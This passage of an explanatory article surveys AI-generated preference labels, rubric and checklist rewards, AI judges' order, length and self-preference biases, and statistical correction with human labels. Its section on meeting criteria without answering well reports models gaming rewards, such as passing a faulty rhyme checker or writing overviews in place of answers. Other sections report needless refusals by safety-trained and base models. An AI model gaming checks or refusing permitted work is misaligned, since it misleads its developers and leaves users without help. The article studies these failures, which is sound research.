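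The researchers wrote the rules and broke them into short statements that are true or false of a reply, such as that it contains a brief apology or judgemental language. A grading model gives the probability φ that each statement is true, and the total reward is

R = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

If judgemental language has a weight of −2, a reply with a 90% chance of containing it loses 1.8 points. Nobody sets these weights by hand. For each request, a model writes an ideal reply, two flawed ones and an unacceptable one, and the rules determine their order. A small program then fits the weights by minimising

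max(0, 1 + R(worse reply) − R(better reply))

This loss is zero once the better reply leads by at least one point. People labelled only 518 replies, which the researchers used to improve the grader's prompts. The grader had to be large. On those replies, the largest model averaged 94% accuracy, and one that had used about a thousandth of the computation averaged 68%.

Mu and colleagues compared the rules with labels from experienced annotators who knew the same policy. For the first three columns, members of the research team judged the replies without knowing which model had written each one. The last column shows how often Llama Guard 2, a separate safety classifier, classified replies to unsafe requests as safe.

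| Safety training | No unsafe content | No needless refusal | F1 | Safe by Llama Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness only) | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% | 85.7% |
| Human labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7% | 98.8% |
| Rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% | 95.2% |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the first two columns, so a low value in either lowers it. The rules scored higher on F1 because they led to fewer needless refusals, but human labels produced the safest assistant. A developer who cares much more about unsafe replies than about refusals might still choose human labels. The human test was also small, with only 70 requests that called for a refusal. The helpfulness score in the formula came from a reward model trained on human labels, so the rules replaced human feedback only for safety, as in Constitutional AI.

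### A separate rubric for each request

General helpfulness is harder to capture in written criteria because a good summary and a good medical answer have little in common. Gunjal and colleagues had a model write a separate rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each request. GPT-4o wrote the rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions and o3-mini wrote those for about 20,000 scientific ones, both working from reference answers. GPT-4o-mini then graded the answers that Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, gave during reinforcement learning.

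In one version, GPT-4o-mini checked each criterion separately and a program computed the weighted average. In another, it read the whole rubric and gave a single score from 1 to 10. The second version did better overall, and it beat training on 1-to-10 scores given without a rubric by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. On difficult multiple-choice science questions, the advantage was up to 7%. Using one fixed list of general criteria for all requests worked less well than writing a rubric for each request.

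A smaller experiment used about 3,500 HealthBench requests for training, for which physicians' own rubrics were available:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Plain score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Score from 1 to 10 against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, with reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

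A model can write rubrics about as useful as those of physicians if it has a good answer to work from. Without one, the rubrics lost most of their advantage over scoring against a reference answer. The result is limited as evidence about human feedback because the comparisons were with other forms of AI scoring, not with preference labels from people. Another weakness is that GPT-4o-mini graded both the training and the final test, so the trained model could have learned to score well with that grader in particular.

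*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) includes a comparison with reward models trained on preference labels. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote a checklist for each of 130,000 real user requests. It first read answers from several smaller models and listed ways they could fail, which gave better checklists than working from the request alone. The same model then scored pairs of answers on each item from 0 to 100, averaging 25 attempts. Where a program could check an item exactly, the program's result was averaged with the model's score. The answer with the higher weighted total became the preferred one for direct preference optimisation.

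| Training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| Same 72B judge, no checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

The first three tests contain detailed instructions, and the last two contain general requests. (The AlpacaEval figures are corrected for length.) Only the checklists improved every score. The judge without a checklist made most of them worse, so the benefit came from the criteria and not just from using a large model as the judge. But the Skywork reward model did better than the checklists on general requests, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval. The claim in the paper's title holds for requests with explicit requirements, but not clearly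 for ordinary conversation.

Training with checklists improved a base model but did not clearly beat supervised fine-tuning. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 38.7 on IFEval and 38.8 on FollowBench. Checklist training raised these scores to 46.2 and 51.7, while supervised fine-tuning on ordinary conversations raised them to 43.1 and 55.8. Grading all the answers took about four days on eight high-end processors.

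Kimi K2, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, uses a form of self-labelling instead of a larger grader. During reinforcement learning, it compares its own answers using written rubrics, and Moonshot keeps its grading accurate by also training it on tasks with results a program can check. These tasks supply the outside information that a purely self-rewarding model lacks, but they can't directly correct its judgement of tone or style, which no program can check.

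### Results from 2026

The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics and checkable rewards as complements. It cites work in which combining checkable rewards for closed problems with rubrics for open questions worked better than using either alone. Rubrics can also help when the right answer is known, by penalising faulty reasoning that happens to reach it.

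Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *RARE* that as training succeeds, the model comes to satisfy some criteria every time. In the flood example, once all 16 summaries name two causes, that criterion adds the same amount to every reward, so it cancels out when rewards are compared within the group. Tian and colleagues change the rubric as training proceeds, and report that both human and model judges preferred the results.

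*RuACT* (2026) deals with the same problem by splitting the exhausted criterion. A model generates narrower ones, such as whether the summary explains how each cause led to the flood. The method keeps up to three that some current answers meet and others fail. These share the original criterion's weight, so a topic doesn't gain importance just because it has more criteria.

*Open Rubric System* (2026) has the highest reported accuracy. It writes criteria for each pair of answers based on how the two differ, and its judge needed no special training. It averaged 89.4 on four tests of agreement with human preferences, 5.1 points above the best open reward model that gives a single score. But higher accuracy may not produce a better assistant, as in Google's comparison of human and AI labels. In the checklist experiments, the Skywork model predicted preferences much better than checklists did,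 yet training with it made the assistant worse on two of the five tests.

Rewards based on the structure of a model's reasoning can also replace preference labels. *SARL* (2026) used only this kind of reward and raised a model's score on WildBench, a test of realistic requests, from 29.9 to 40.3. Direct preference optimisation on preference labels reached 30.3. The two methods used different training algorithms, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

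### Meeting the criteria without answering well

A criterion stands in for what the developer wants, and a model in training will find answers that satisfy only the criterion. In one of AutoIF's published examples, the instruction asks for five lines that rhyme in the pattern AABBA, but the checking program compares only the last character of each line and looks for the pattern AAABB. The model's answer passes because its first three lines end in commas and the last two in full stops. The model had written both the program and its test cases, so the tests could share the program's mistake and fail to catch it.

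Adding a second, different kind of check catches some of these failures. When asked to translate a greeting into Spanish, one model in the checklist experiments produced a jumble of several languages. It got full marks from the program and from the judge without a checklist, but zero from the judge with a checklist. Early in the same project, models learned to write an overview of an answer instead of the answer. Because the researchers noticed this, they were able to fix it by adding a criterion to every checklist that required a direct and suitable response.

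Criteria can also leave out what matters most. A summary of the flood article could meet all three conditions while misstating the number of deaths. On RewardBench, checklist scores favored the safer answer 71% of the time, compared with 93% for the Skywork model. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* warns against using checklists in place of safety training.

The clearest evidence of harm comes from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which trained a model on medical rubrics. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, the trained model gained 5.5 points for coverage over the untrained one but lost 28.1 points on criteria from physicians. With a judge from the same family as the training grader, the gain was 17.7 points and the loss was 8.2, so a developer who relied on that judge would have seen mostly improvement. The problem may be less severe outside medicine.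 With a writing rubric, simply naming an item raised the score by 1.3 points, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

Longer rubrics help only up to a point, because many open-ended requests have several good answers that share few features. It is hard to list in advance what makes a eulogy moving, for example, but people can often say which of two eulogies is better. Some recent methods derive their criteria from such comparisons. *QUBRIC* (2026) prompts a model to turn explicit limits, such as a word count, directly into criteria, and to derive the rest from what a stronger answer does that a weaker one doesn't. The stronger answer comes from a teacher and the weaker one from the model in training, so the method assumes a preference before any criteria exist. *Open Rubric System* also compares answers in pairs. For requests of this kind, criteria make a preference more explicit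 and easier to check, but they don't remove the need for one.

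## What errors do AI labels introduce, and how many human labels correct them?

Many requests have no checkable answer and no complete list of criteria, so developers still need preference labels for them. When those labels come from a model, the number of mistakes matters less than whether they follow a pattern.

### Random and systematic error

Suppose people prefer a short answer to a long one 70% of the time. A labeller that has the same preference but flips 20% of its labels at random chooses the short answer in 0.8 · 70% + 0.2 · 30% = 62% of cases. The random flips make the preference look weaker but don't reverse it. A developer who knows the flip rate can recover the original figure, since (0.62 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 0.70.

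Another labeller makes no random mistakes but is biased towards long answers. The effect of this bias is easiest to calculate in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), the scale of a reward model's score differences. A 70% preference for the short answer is 0.85 log-odds. If the bias shifts this by 1.5 towards the long answer, the result is −0.65, and the labeller chooses the short answer only 34% of the time.

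The table shows how often most of the labels favour the short answer when the developer collects labels for many pairs of this kind.

| Number of labels | 20% random flips | Length bias |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | about 89% | about 5% |
| 101 | about 99% | less than 0.1% |

Taking the majority of more labels makes the result more reliable when a labeller's errors are random, but more consistently wrong when the labeller is biased. With 20% of labels flipped at random, the developer still needs about three times as many labels to estimate the preference equally well, and with 40% flipped, about 30 times as many.

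### The order of the answers

Many labelling models favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, as PaLM 2 L did in Google's experiments. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini voted mostly for the first answer on 21 of 29 questions, more than chance would easily explain. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which could be chance. But both models showed a significant order effect on 24 individual questions, so an almost even total can hide strong effects.

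*WARP* (2026), a paper on modelling public opinion, found order bias in all five of its AI judges, which came from five companies and included models from 2025. The researchers presented each pair of answers in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as ties. Claude Sonnet 4 tied in 46% of comparisons, though some of those answers may have been equally good. When the judges preferred one answer, they agreed on which one 85% to 100% of the time. Swapping the order therefore removes unreliable verdicts, but it doubles the number of judgments needed and can leave many pairs without a usable label.

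Randomly shuffling the two answers before labelling makes order bias less harmful for training. The reward model is not given the order in which the labeller read them, so the bias becomes random error, which more labels can overcome. The error is systematic only if position correlates with something else, for instance if the newer model's answer always comes first.

### Length, style and self-preference

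Shuffling the answers doesn't correct a bias towards a property of the answer itself, of which length is the best-known example. In *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the labels from a small reward model differed from the dataset's own mainly on wordiness and formatting. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) puts length bias at roughly 10–20% and order bias at roughly 5–15%, and reports that judges reward a confident tone even when the content is wrong.

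The usual correction estimates how much length contributes to a judge's verdicts and subtracts it, as Lee and colleagues did with human verdicts. This helps, but *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) calls length bias a persistent issue, and *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) describes both length and order bias similarly. Subtracting the whole effect can also overcorrect, because people sometimes want the extra detail, and only human labels can show how much they want it.

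An AI labeller's rating may also depend on how the prompt describes an answer. *BiasScope* (2026) describes a bias in which judges rate the same text differently when told it is an improved version. A developer who asks a model to compare an answer with its revision should therefore not reveal which is which.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text that it wrote. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) reported it in models of that time, and it persists. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight judges assessed several models' answers, including their own, to medical questions. The table gives the results for four of the judges.

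| Judge | Self-preference in rankings | Self-preference in scores | Win rate of own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |

A judge's high win rate for its own answers is weak evidence of bias. Claude Opus 5 nearly always preferred its own answers, but the eight judges together also ranked its answers first in 69.3% of judgements. The other columns are more informative, but their results differ. Claude Sonnet 5 favoured its own answers when ranking and marked them down slightly when scoring. The size of the bias thus depends on both the judge and whether the developer asks it to rank or score the answers.

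The paper found that the self-preference was not explained by answer quality, answer order or knowing which model wrote an answer. Hiding the models' names is therefore not enough to remove it. Hiding them is still sensible, because *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that such names can bias a verdict in either direction.

In Constitutional AI, one model wrote both answers in each pair, so the labeller could not favour its own answer over another model's. This self-preference matters more when a pair includes an answer by the labeller, as in some of Sharma and colleagues' experiments. Even when the labeller wrote neither answer, it may prefer the one closer to its own style, and training then moves the assistant towards that style.

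### How training amplifies a small bias

A bias too small to notice in the labels can dominate the trained assistant's behaviour. Suppose people slightly prefer short answers, choosing them 52.5% of the time when all else is equal, which is a preference of 0.1 log-odds. The AI labeller adds 0.3 log-odds in favour of long answers, so it chooses the long answer 55% of the time. Before training, half of the assistant's answers are long.

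Reinforcement learning with a drift penalty of weight β multiplies the odds of a long answer by e^(d/β), where d is the reward for a long answer minus the reward for a short one. With β at 0.1, the results are:

| Labels | d | Change in the odds | Long answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| From people | −0.1 | × 0.37 | 27% |
| From the biased labeller | +0.2 | × 7.4 | 88% |

The two sets of labels differ by 7.5 percentage points, while the two assistants differ by 61 points. The calculation assumes that training reaches its theoretical optimum, which real training only approaches.

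Training also moves the assistant towards answers that were rare among the labelled pairs. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that a reward model can be accurate on average over those pairs and still be badly wrong about the answers that training favours. The stock reassurances of the overtrained Constitutional AI assistants probably arose this way. One precaution the survey describes is averaging several reward models. This makes training less sensitive to the errors of any one model, but it can't remove a length bias that they all learned from the same labels.

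### When the judge shares the labeller's bias

Suppose the developer compares the two assistants from the table, using the biased labeller as the judge. The labeller picks the assistant that mostly writes long answers in 53% of comparisons, while people pick it in only 48%. The developer would therefore measure a small improvement where people would see a small loss. Dubois and colleagues saw a stronger version of this when GPT-4 both labelled and judged. Its judgements did not show the decline that human judges had noticed.

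*Preference Leakage* (2025) found that AI judges tended to favour models trained on data generated by the judge itself or by a related model. Two models counted as related if one derived from the other or both belonged to the same family. The paper considers this bias harder to detect than those already known. One likely reason is that the judge wrote neither of the answers it compares, so a developer who checks only for self-preference would miss it.

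In the medical rubric experiment of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a judge from the same model family also missed most of the harm, so a developer should at least use a judge from another family. A different judge won't catch biases that most families share, such as favoring longer answers, so the test also needs some human judges.

### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

People can label a random sample of the pairs that the AI has labelled, and the differences between the two sets of labels give an estimate of the AI's bias. The developer then corrects the AI labels on all the other pairs. The general method is prediction-powered inference, which Frankel and colleagues adapt to training. For a simple share, such as how often the short answer wins, the estimate is

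h + λ · (A − a)

Here h is the share based on human labels in the sample, a is the share based on AI labels in the same sample, and A is the share based on AI labels for all the other pairs. Suppose people choose the short answer in 70% of the sample, and the AI chooses it in 64% of the sample and 65% of the other pairs. With λ set to 1, the corrected share is 70 + (65 − 64) = 71%.

If the sample is random, A and a estimate the same quantity, so their difference is zero on average. The estimate is therefore right on average for any fixed λ, however biased the AI is. The choice of λ affects only the noise, and when λ is zero the AI labels have no effect on the estimate.

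AI labels contribute more when they match individual human labels more often. The following figures assume 400 human labels, an unlimited supply of AI labels, the example's shares of 70% and 64%, and the best value of λ. If the AI matches a person's label on 90% of pairs, the estimate is as precise as one from about 1,030 human labels. If it matches on 75%, the estimate is as precise as one from about 500. The lower rate is more realistic, because people agree with each other on only about 63% to 77% of pairs in the datasets described earlier. More AI labels wouldn't make either estimate more precise, since the remaining error comes from the human sample.

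Merely detecting a bias takes fewer labels. If AI and human labels agree on 75% of pairs, a bias of 6 points is twice its standard error with about 275 human-labelled pairs. A bias of 3 points needs about four times as many. If the developer suspects that the bias differs between subjects, such as medicine and coding, each subject needs its own sample of that size.

### What the 2026 guarantees assume

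Training an assistant involves much more than one share. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* applies the same idea to direct preference optimisation. It computes the training loss on the AI-labelled pairs and subtracts an estimate of the error in that loss:

corrected loss = loss on AI labels − average of w · (loss with the AI's label − loss with the person's label)

The average covers the pairs that people labelled. The weight w adjusts for the difference if the answers in those pairs came from a different model than the answers in the AI-labelled set. It is large for pairs that are more typical of the AI-labelled set than of the human-labelled set.

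The paper proves that the resulting assistant approaches the best possible one, with an error that grows no faster than

√(v/N) + √(v·ν/n) + √ν · (error in w)

N is the number of AI labels, n the number of human labels, v the complexity of the model and ν the rate at which the AI and people disagree. So an AI labeller that rarely disagrees with people needs few human labels to correct it. The bound leaves out constant factors, so a developer can't use it to calculate how many human labels to buy.

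The proof assumes that people's preferences follow from a single reward score that the model can represent, and that the model's complexity is limited. It also assumes that every relevant kind of answer has a reasonable chance of appearing among the human-labelled pairs, because nobody can estimate a bias on answers that people never saw. The bound is useful only if ν is small. When each label comes from one annotator and annotators disagree on a quarter of pairs, even an excellent AI labeller has a large ν.

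A second method in the paper directly estimates how often people would prefer the trained model to the starting one, instead of using a single reward score. Its error depends mainly on the product of the errors in the weights and in the AI's preferences, so high accuracy in one makes up for some inaccuracy in the other. But the main guarantee also assumes that both errors shrink towards zero, which isn't true if the AI's preferences have a length bias that stays the same size.

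Most of the experiments test the method on random error, which is easier to correct than the systematic bias the method was designed for. In these experiments, the researchers created the "AI" labels by flipping 40% of the correct labels at random, then restored the correct ones for a fifth of the pairs. One further experiment used a real weak labeller, Qwen3-1.7B, with the much larger Qwen3-30B in the role of the human. The table shows win rates against reference answers.

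| Test | All labels pooled | Corrected | Only correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, random flips | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue, random flips | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, weak labeller | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

With random flips, the correction closed about 90% of the gap between pooled and correct labels. With the weak labeller it closed 60%, or 53% when the model's outputs were sampled more randomly. The second method did worse in a similar test on summaries, in which Qwen3-30B was the weak labeller and gpt-oss-20b stood in for the human. It closed 21% of the gap in one setting and 13% in the other. Models judged all of these results, and in the weak-labeller test the judge was the same Qwen3-30B that had supplied the "human" labels. The method clearly beats pooling the labels, but these tests haven't shown that people find the resulting assistant better.

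Results are more favourable in image generation, where *DeDPO* (2026) reports that training on corrected synthetic labels matched or exceeded training on fully human-labelled data. It is unknown whether this carries over to assistants.

### Accuracy by share of human labels

Removing all of the estimated bias isn't always the best policy. With only a few human labels, the estimate of the bias is so noisy that subtracting it can do more harm than the bias itself. Frankel and colleagues therefore remove only part of it. In their analysis, the best fraction is

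a = B² / (B² + S/n)

where B is the size of the bias and S/n is the noise that remains from n human labels. For a bias of 6 points and the 75% agreement rate used above, S is about 0.17. With 400 human labels, a is 0.89, so the method should remove nearly all of the bias. With 20 labels it should remove only 30%. A developer doesn't know B in advance, so ABC-Align adjusts the fraction as training proceeds.

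The test used a reward model built from Llama-3.2-3B and about 80,000 comparisons from the Skywork project. Roughly 4,000 pairs (5%) kept their original labels, and weaker models labeled the rest. The table shows how often the resulting reward models chose the better answer.

| Labeller | Agreement with original labels | Original labels only | All labels pooled | Full correction | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
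| Llama-3.2-1B | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2-large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained model | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

Simply pooling human and AI labels helped when the AI labeller agreed with people often enough, and hurt otherwise. In this experiment, the break-even point was between 66% and 74% agreement. A developer who adds AI labels without measuring their agreement with people may therefore get a worse reward model than from the human labels alone.

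Part of ABC-Align's advantage may come from a side effect of the training procedure, or from chance. It gained five points from an untrained model's labels, which agreed with the originals no more often than coin flips would and so should have provided no useful information. It also did better with the 74% labeller than with the 82% one.

In another experiment, the researchers used direct preference optimisation on about 60,000 pairs and flipped 10% of the labels outside the trusted set at random:

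| Share of trusted labels | Trusted labels only | All labels pooled | Full correction | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 67% | 69% | 72% |
| 30% | 68% | 70% | 72% | 75% |

A model trained on cheap labels pooled with 5% trusted labels, about 3,000 pairs, ranked held-out pairs almost as well as one trained on 30% trusted labels alone. But the errors in the cheap labels were random flips, the mildest kind of error, and the experiment did not measure the quality of the model's answers. The trusted labels came from UltraFeedback, a dataset whose labels are AI-generated rather than human, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

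### Which comparisons should people label?

A developer with a fixed budget can also choose which pairs people label. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information in a label is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance that one answer wins. This product is 0.25 for an even match and about 0.05 when one answer wins 95% of the time, so a label on the lopsided pair is roughly a fifth as informative. The information also grows with the difference between the two answers' features, because comparing near-identical answers reveals little about what people value.

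Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated how choosing which items to compare could reduce the number of comparisons needed. They gave 100 items hidden quality scores and estimated the scores from noisy comparisons. Their best method runs in rounds, like a chess tournament, and pairs the items whose comparison would be most informative given the results so far. With fewer than 2,500 comparisons, it did as well as the usual method did with about 17,500 random comparisons.

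Developers of assistants would probably save far less than that 86%. A hundred items form only 4,950 different pairs, so the random method was repeating comparisons. An assistant's reward model has to judge answers that nobody has compared. The tournament also needs several rounds, and people have to wait for new pairs after each one.

A test with language models found a smaller gain. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) chose pairs of answers to compare by estimating how uncertain a reward model was about each pair. Some settings favoured uncertain pairs, and others favoured pairs of strong answers. After 1,400 comparisons, accuracy was 59.7% with the best setting and 56.1% with random pairs. After 3,500, the figures were 63.5% and 54.9%, but they came from a single run, and accuracy with random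 pairs had fallen despite the extra data. The model had only 70 million parameters, and another reward model judged the pairs instead of people. The results suggest that choosing pairs this way helps, but they don't establish by how much.

A reward model's prediction for a pair of responses may be near 50% because the model hasn't yet learned which one people prefer, or because people disagree. A human label helps the model learn in the first case, but one more label won't settle a real disagreement, so a prediction near 50% can be a misleading sign that a pair needs a human label. Methods that measure the uncertainty in the model's scores try to find the pairs it can still learn from.

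Routing adds another decision, whether a person or the AI should label a given pair. The survey describes methods that choose the pair and the annotator together. They give each annotator j a reliability β_j:

P(j prefers A to B) = sigmoid(β_j · (r(A) − r(B)))

If A's score is one point higher, an annotator with a reliability (β_j) of 2 chooses it 88% of the time, and one with a reliability of 0.5 chooses it only 62% of the time. This model can be used to send difficult pairs to an expert and easy ones to a cheap labeller. However, it describes a biased AI poorly, because it assumes that any annotator with a positive β_j prefers the better answer more often than not, and a labeller with a strong length bias can consistently prefer the worse one. A routing method for AI labels therefore needs an extra term for length and any other suspected bias. It should send people the pairs where that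 term could change the verdict, such as a good short answer against a weaker long one.

Choosing pairs this way makes bias harder to measure, because the correction depends on the human-labelled pairs being a random sample of all the pairs. If people see mostly pairs on which the AI is likely to fail, the AI looks worse than it is and the correction overshoots. Weighting each pair by the inverse of its probability of being chosen solves this in principle, provided that every pair had some chance of being chosen. The simplest solution is to set aside part of the labelling budget for a random sample and choose the rest freely.

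When a task has exact answers that are expensive to obtain, the developer can also split the budget between buying those answers and having people judge which of two AI-generated answers is closer to the truth. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) finds that a mixture of exact answers and human comparisons is optimal.

### When is one person's label the worse signal?

Human labels are noisy and biased too, so using them as the standard needs some justification. Suppose that in each pair of answers, 70% of people prefer one answer to the other, and the developer wants to know which one the majority prefers. One person's label is right 70% of the time, so an AI that is right 80% of the time is more accurate than one person. It also beats a majority vote of three people, which is right 78% of the time, but not a vote of nine people, which is right 90% of the time.

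Wen and colleagues' self-labelled data matched the majority view of four people slightly better than individual crowdworkers' labels did. One person's labels are especially unreliable when the task is beyond that person's expertise, or when people's values differ on the question, since a single label then records only one person's values. According to the survey, the same person's reliability can also vary by subject, so someone who labels recipes well may label code badly.

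The AI's advantage on single pairs doesn't extend to the whole dataset, because asking more people brings the vote closer to the majority view, while asking the same AI again mostly repeats its mistakes. If those mistakes share a pattern, training amplifies it. A few hundred human labels can therefore reveal a bias that a million AI labels would repeat, even though the human labels are individually unreliable and less consistent.

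People can also make the same mistakes as each other. Anthropic's crowdworkers rewarded evasive answers, and *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* notes that human judges, like models, often prefer assertive answers that are wrong. Statistical correction can't remove such errors, because it treats any departure from the human labels as bias and would move a more accurate AI's labels back towards the human ones. Where people are reliably wrong, a developer needs a different standard, such as an expert's verdict or a fact that a program can check. A correction based on 400 labels from one group of contractors also makes the AI agree with that group, whose preferences people elsewhere may not share.

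## Where does human judgement remain when AI supplies the labels?

Correcting AI labels with a few hundred human ones makes the human contribution easy to see, but most descriptions of training make it less clear. Even if nobody compared an assistant's answers, people wrote the text it learned from, decided what counted as a good answer and judged when the assistant was ready.

### The people behind an AI label

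People influence AI labels most directly through written principles, which concentrate human judgement in a few sentences. Constitutional AI used 16 principles to produce 182,831 comparisons, an average of about 11,400 per principle. If InstructGPT's 40 contractors had shared their 33,000 requests equally, each would have ranked the answers to about 825. A badly worded principle can therefore do more damage than a careless contractor, but it is also easier to find and correct.

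Human judgement also enters through the labelling model. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude did much of the labelling and judging in the experiments described so far, and all three had learned from human feedback. A developer who uses such a model without buying any labels still depends on the human labels its makers bought, including any biases in them. Internal Coherence Maximization avoids this particular dependence by using a base model as the labeller.

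Requests determine which tasks the assistant is trained on. A model can write them, but it usually starts from human examples, such as the 175 tasks behind Self-Instruct. Dromedary's count of fewer than 300 lines of human input includes these examples but not the pretraining text, which is by far the largest human contribution. People wrote that text for other purposes, but a base model that recognises a polite answer has learned from it what politeness is.

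### Chatbot text in pretraining data

Since late 2022, the web has also contained more and more text from ChatGPT and similar assistants, and some developers deliberately add such text to pretraining data. A base model trained on this text can pick up habits that earlier assistants learned from human labels. If it does, an experiment that starts from that model uses human feedback indirectly, even if nobody labels anything during the experiment.

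In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six base models 500 mathematics questions with no instructions, examples or chat format. GPT-4o-mini classified each output as an attempt to answer the question or a mere continuation of the text. The Qwen2.5 models attempted an answer every time. The Llama and DeepSeek models did so less often, but their rate rose when the researchers put the question into a suitable template.

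Two Qwen2.5 models specialised in mathematics also answered best when given only the question. The table shows their average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 33.1% | 38.2% |
| Question after four worked examples | 19.7% | 23.8% |
| Qwen's chat format | 24.2% | 26.5% |
| Format used for DeepSeek's R1-Zero | 7.9% | 0.0% |

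Worked examples normally help a base model, but oddly, they hurt here. Qwen2.5-Math's pretraining data included question-and-answer pairs from a chat model. Liu and colleagues suspect that its developers joined each question directly to its answer, which would teach the model to answer without any template. They conclude that such a model already resembles one that has had supervised fine-tuning.

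DeepSeek-V3-Base, the starting point for R1-Zero, had the lowest answering rate of the six models. Its web data included answers from OpenAI's models, but these evidently hadn't turned it into an assistant. With R1-Zero's template, however, the base model already wrote remarks such as "wait" and went back to check its steps, so reinforcement learning probably strengthened an existing behaviour.

*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) found a similar difference when it trained base models by reinforcement learning without any correct answers. The method worked on Qwen2.5 but failed on Llama 3, whose answers were too inconsistent for training to converge. The paper suggests that Qwen2.5 had an advantage because its pretraining data included question-and-answer pairs written by tuned Qwen2 models. Gunjal and colleagues' rubric experiments and part of the checklist work started from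 the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, so their gains may not carry over to a base model without such data.

Refusals are a more specific sign of chatbot influence, since people rarely begin a reply with "As an AI". In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and counted replies that opened with common refusal phrases. On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests, while their tuned versions refused 90%. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests.

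One of the three, LLaMA 1, learned almost entirely from text that predates ChatGPT. It also refused about half the requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, while its tuned version gave long moral explanations. The two newer models, from the Qwen and Gemma families, often refused in the style of a chatbot. The researchers then looked for a direction in the models' internal activity that separates harmful from harmless requests. Removing this direction nearly eliminated refusals in the newer base models, as it does in tuned ones, but removing it did not work in LLaMA 1. This suggests that tuning the newer models mainly strengthened a mechanism they already had.

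Chatbot text is only one possible cause. LLaMA 1 is also a less capable model, and Google had filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data. Another check suggests the prompt can matter more than the pretraining data. According to the discussion under *Base LLMs refuse too*, Pythia-12B, whose training text predates ChatGPT, refused 13% of the requests when the prompt used a plain "User" and "Assistant" layout. When the prompt also described a helpful and polite assistant, the model refused all of them, though often by claiming that it didn't understand.

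Not every recent base model behaves like an assistant. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, the base and tuned versions of Qwen3-1.7B differed in what they wrote about when answering questions that invited introspection. The word "philosophy" appeared in 34% of the tuned model's outputs and in fewer than 9% of the base model's. The two received differently formatted prompts, so tuning may not account for the whole gap.

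In the strongest cases, developers deliberately put instruction data into pretraining. Accidental leakage may also have an effect, but none of these experiments compared otherwise identical models trained with and without chatbot text.

### What a clean test would need

The same problem arose with a different task in *Unsupervised End-to-End Task-Oriented Dialogue with LLMs* (2024). Its method was supposed to need no labelled examples, but the model might have seen some in pretraining. According to the paper, the ideal test would be to pretrain an identical model without them. As an easier check, the researchers searched the pretraining data for labelled examples and put three of them into the prompt to estimate how much they could inflate the results. Outsiders can run this check only if the developer has published the pretraining data.

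*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out that telling a modern model to act as if it knew nothing after 2021 doesn't reliably remove its later knowledge. Some researchers have instead trained models only on old text. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin" on web text, using the same architecture and amount of computation.

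Talkie's developers avoided existing chat data when training it to converse. They first fine-tuned it on requests and answers built from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar books. They then had it answer new requests, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge the answers, and trained it on the resulting preferences. During this stage, the judge's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. So the old books alone produced a rather poor assistant, and much of the improvement came from a modern model's labels. Those labels also had side effects, since an earlier, smaller talkie spoke in numbered lists after this stage. A final round of fine-tuning used conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

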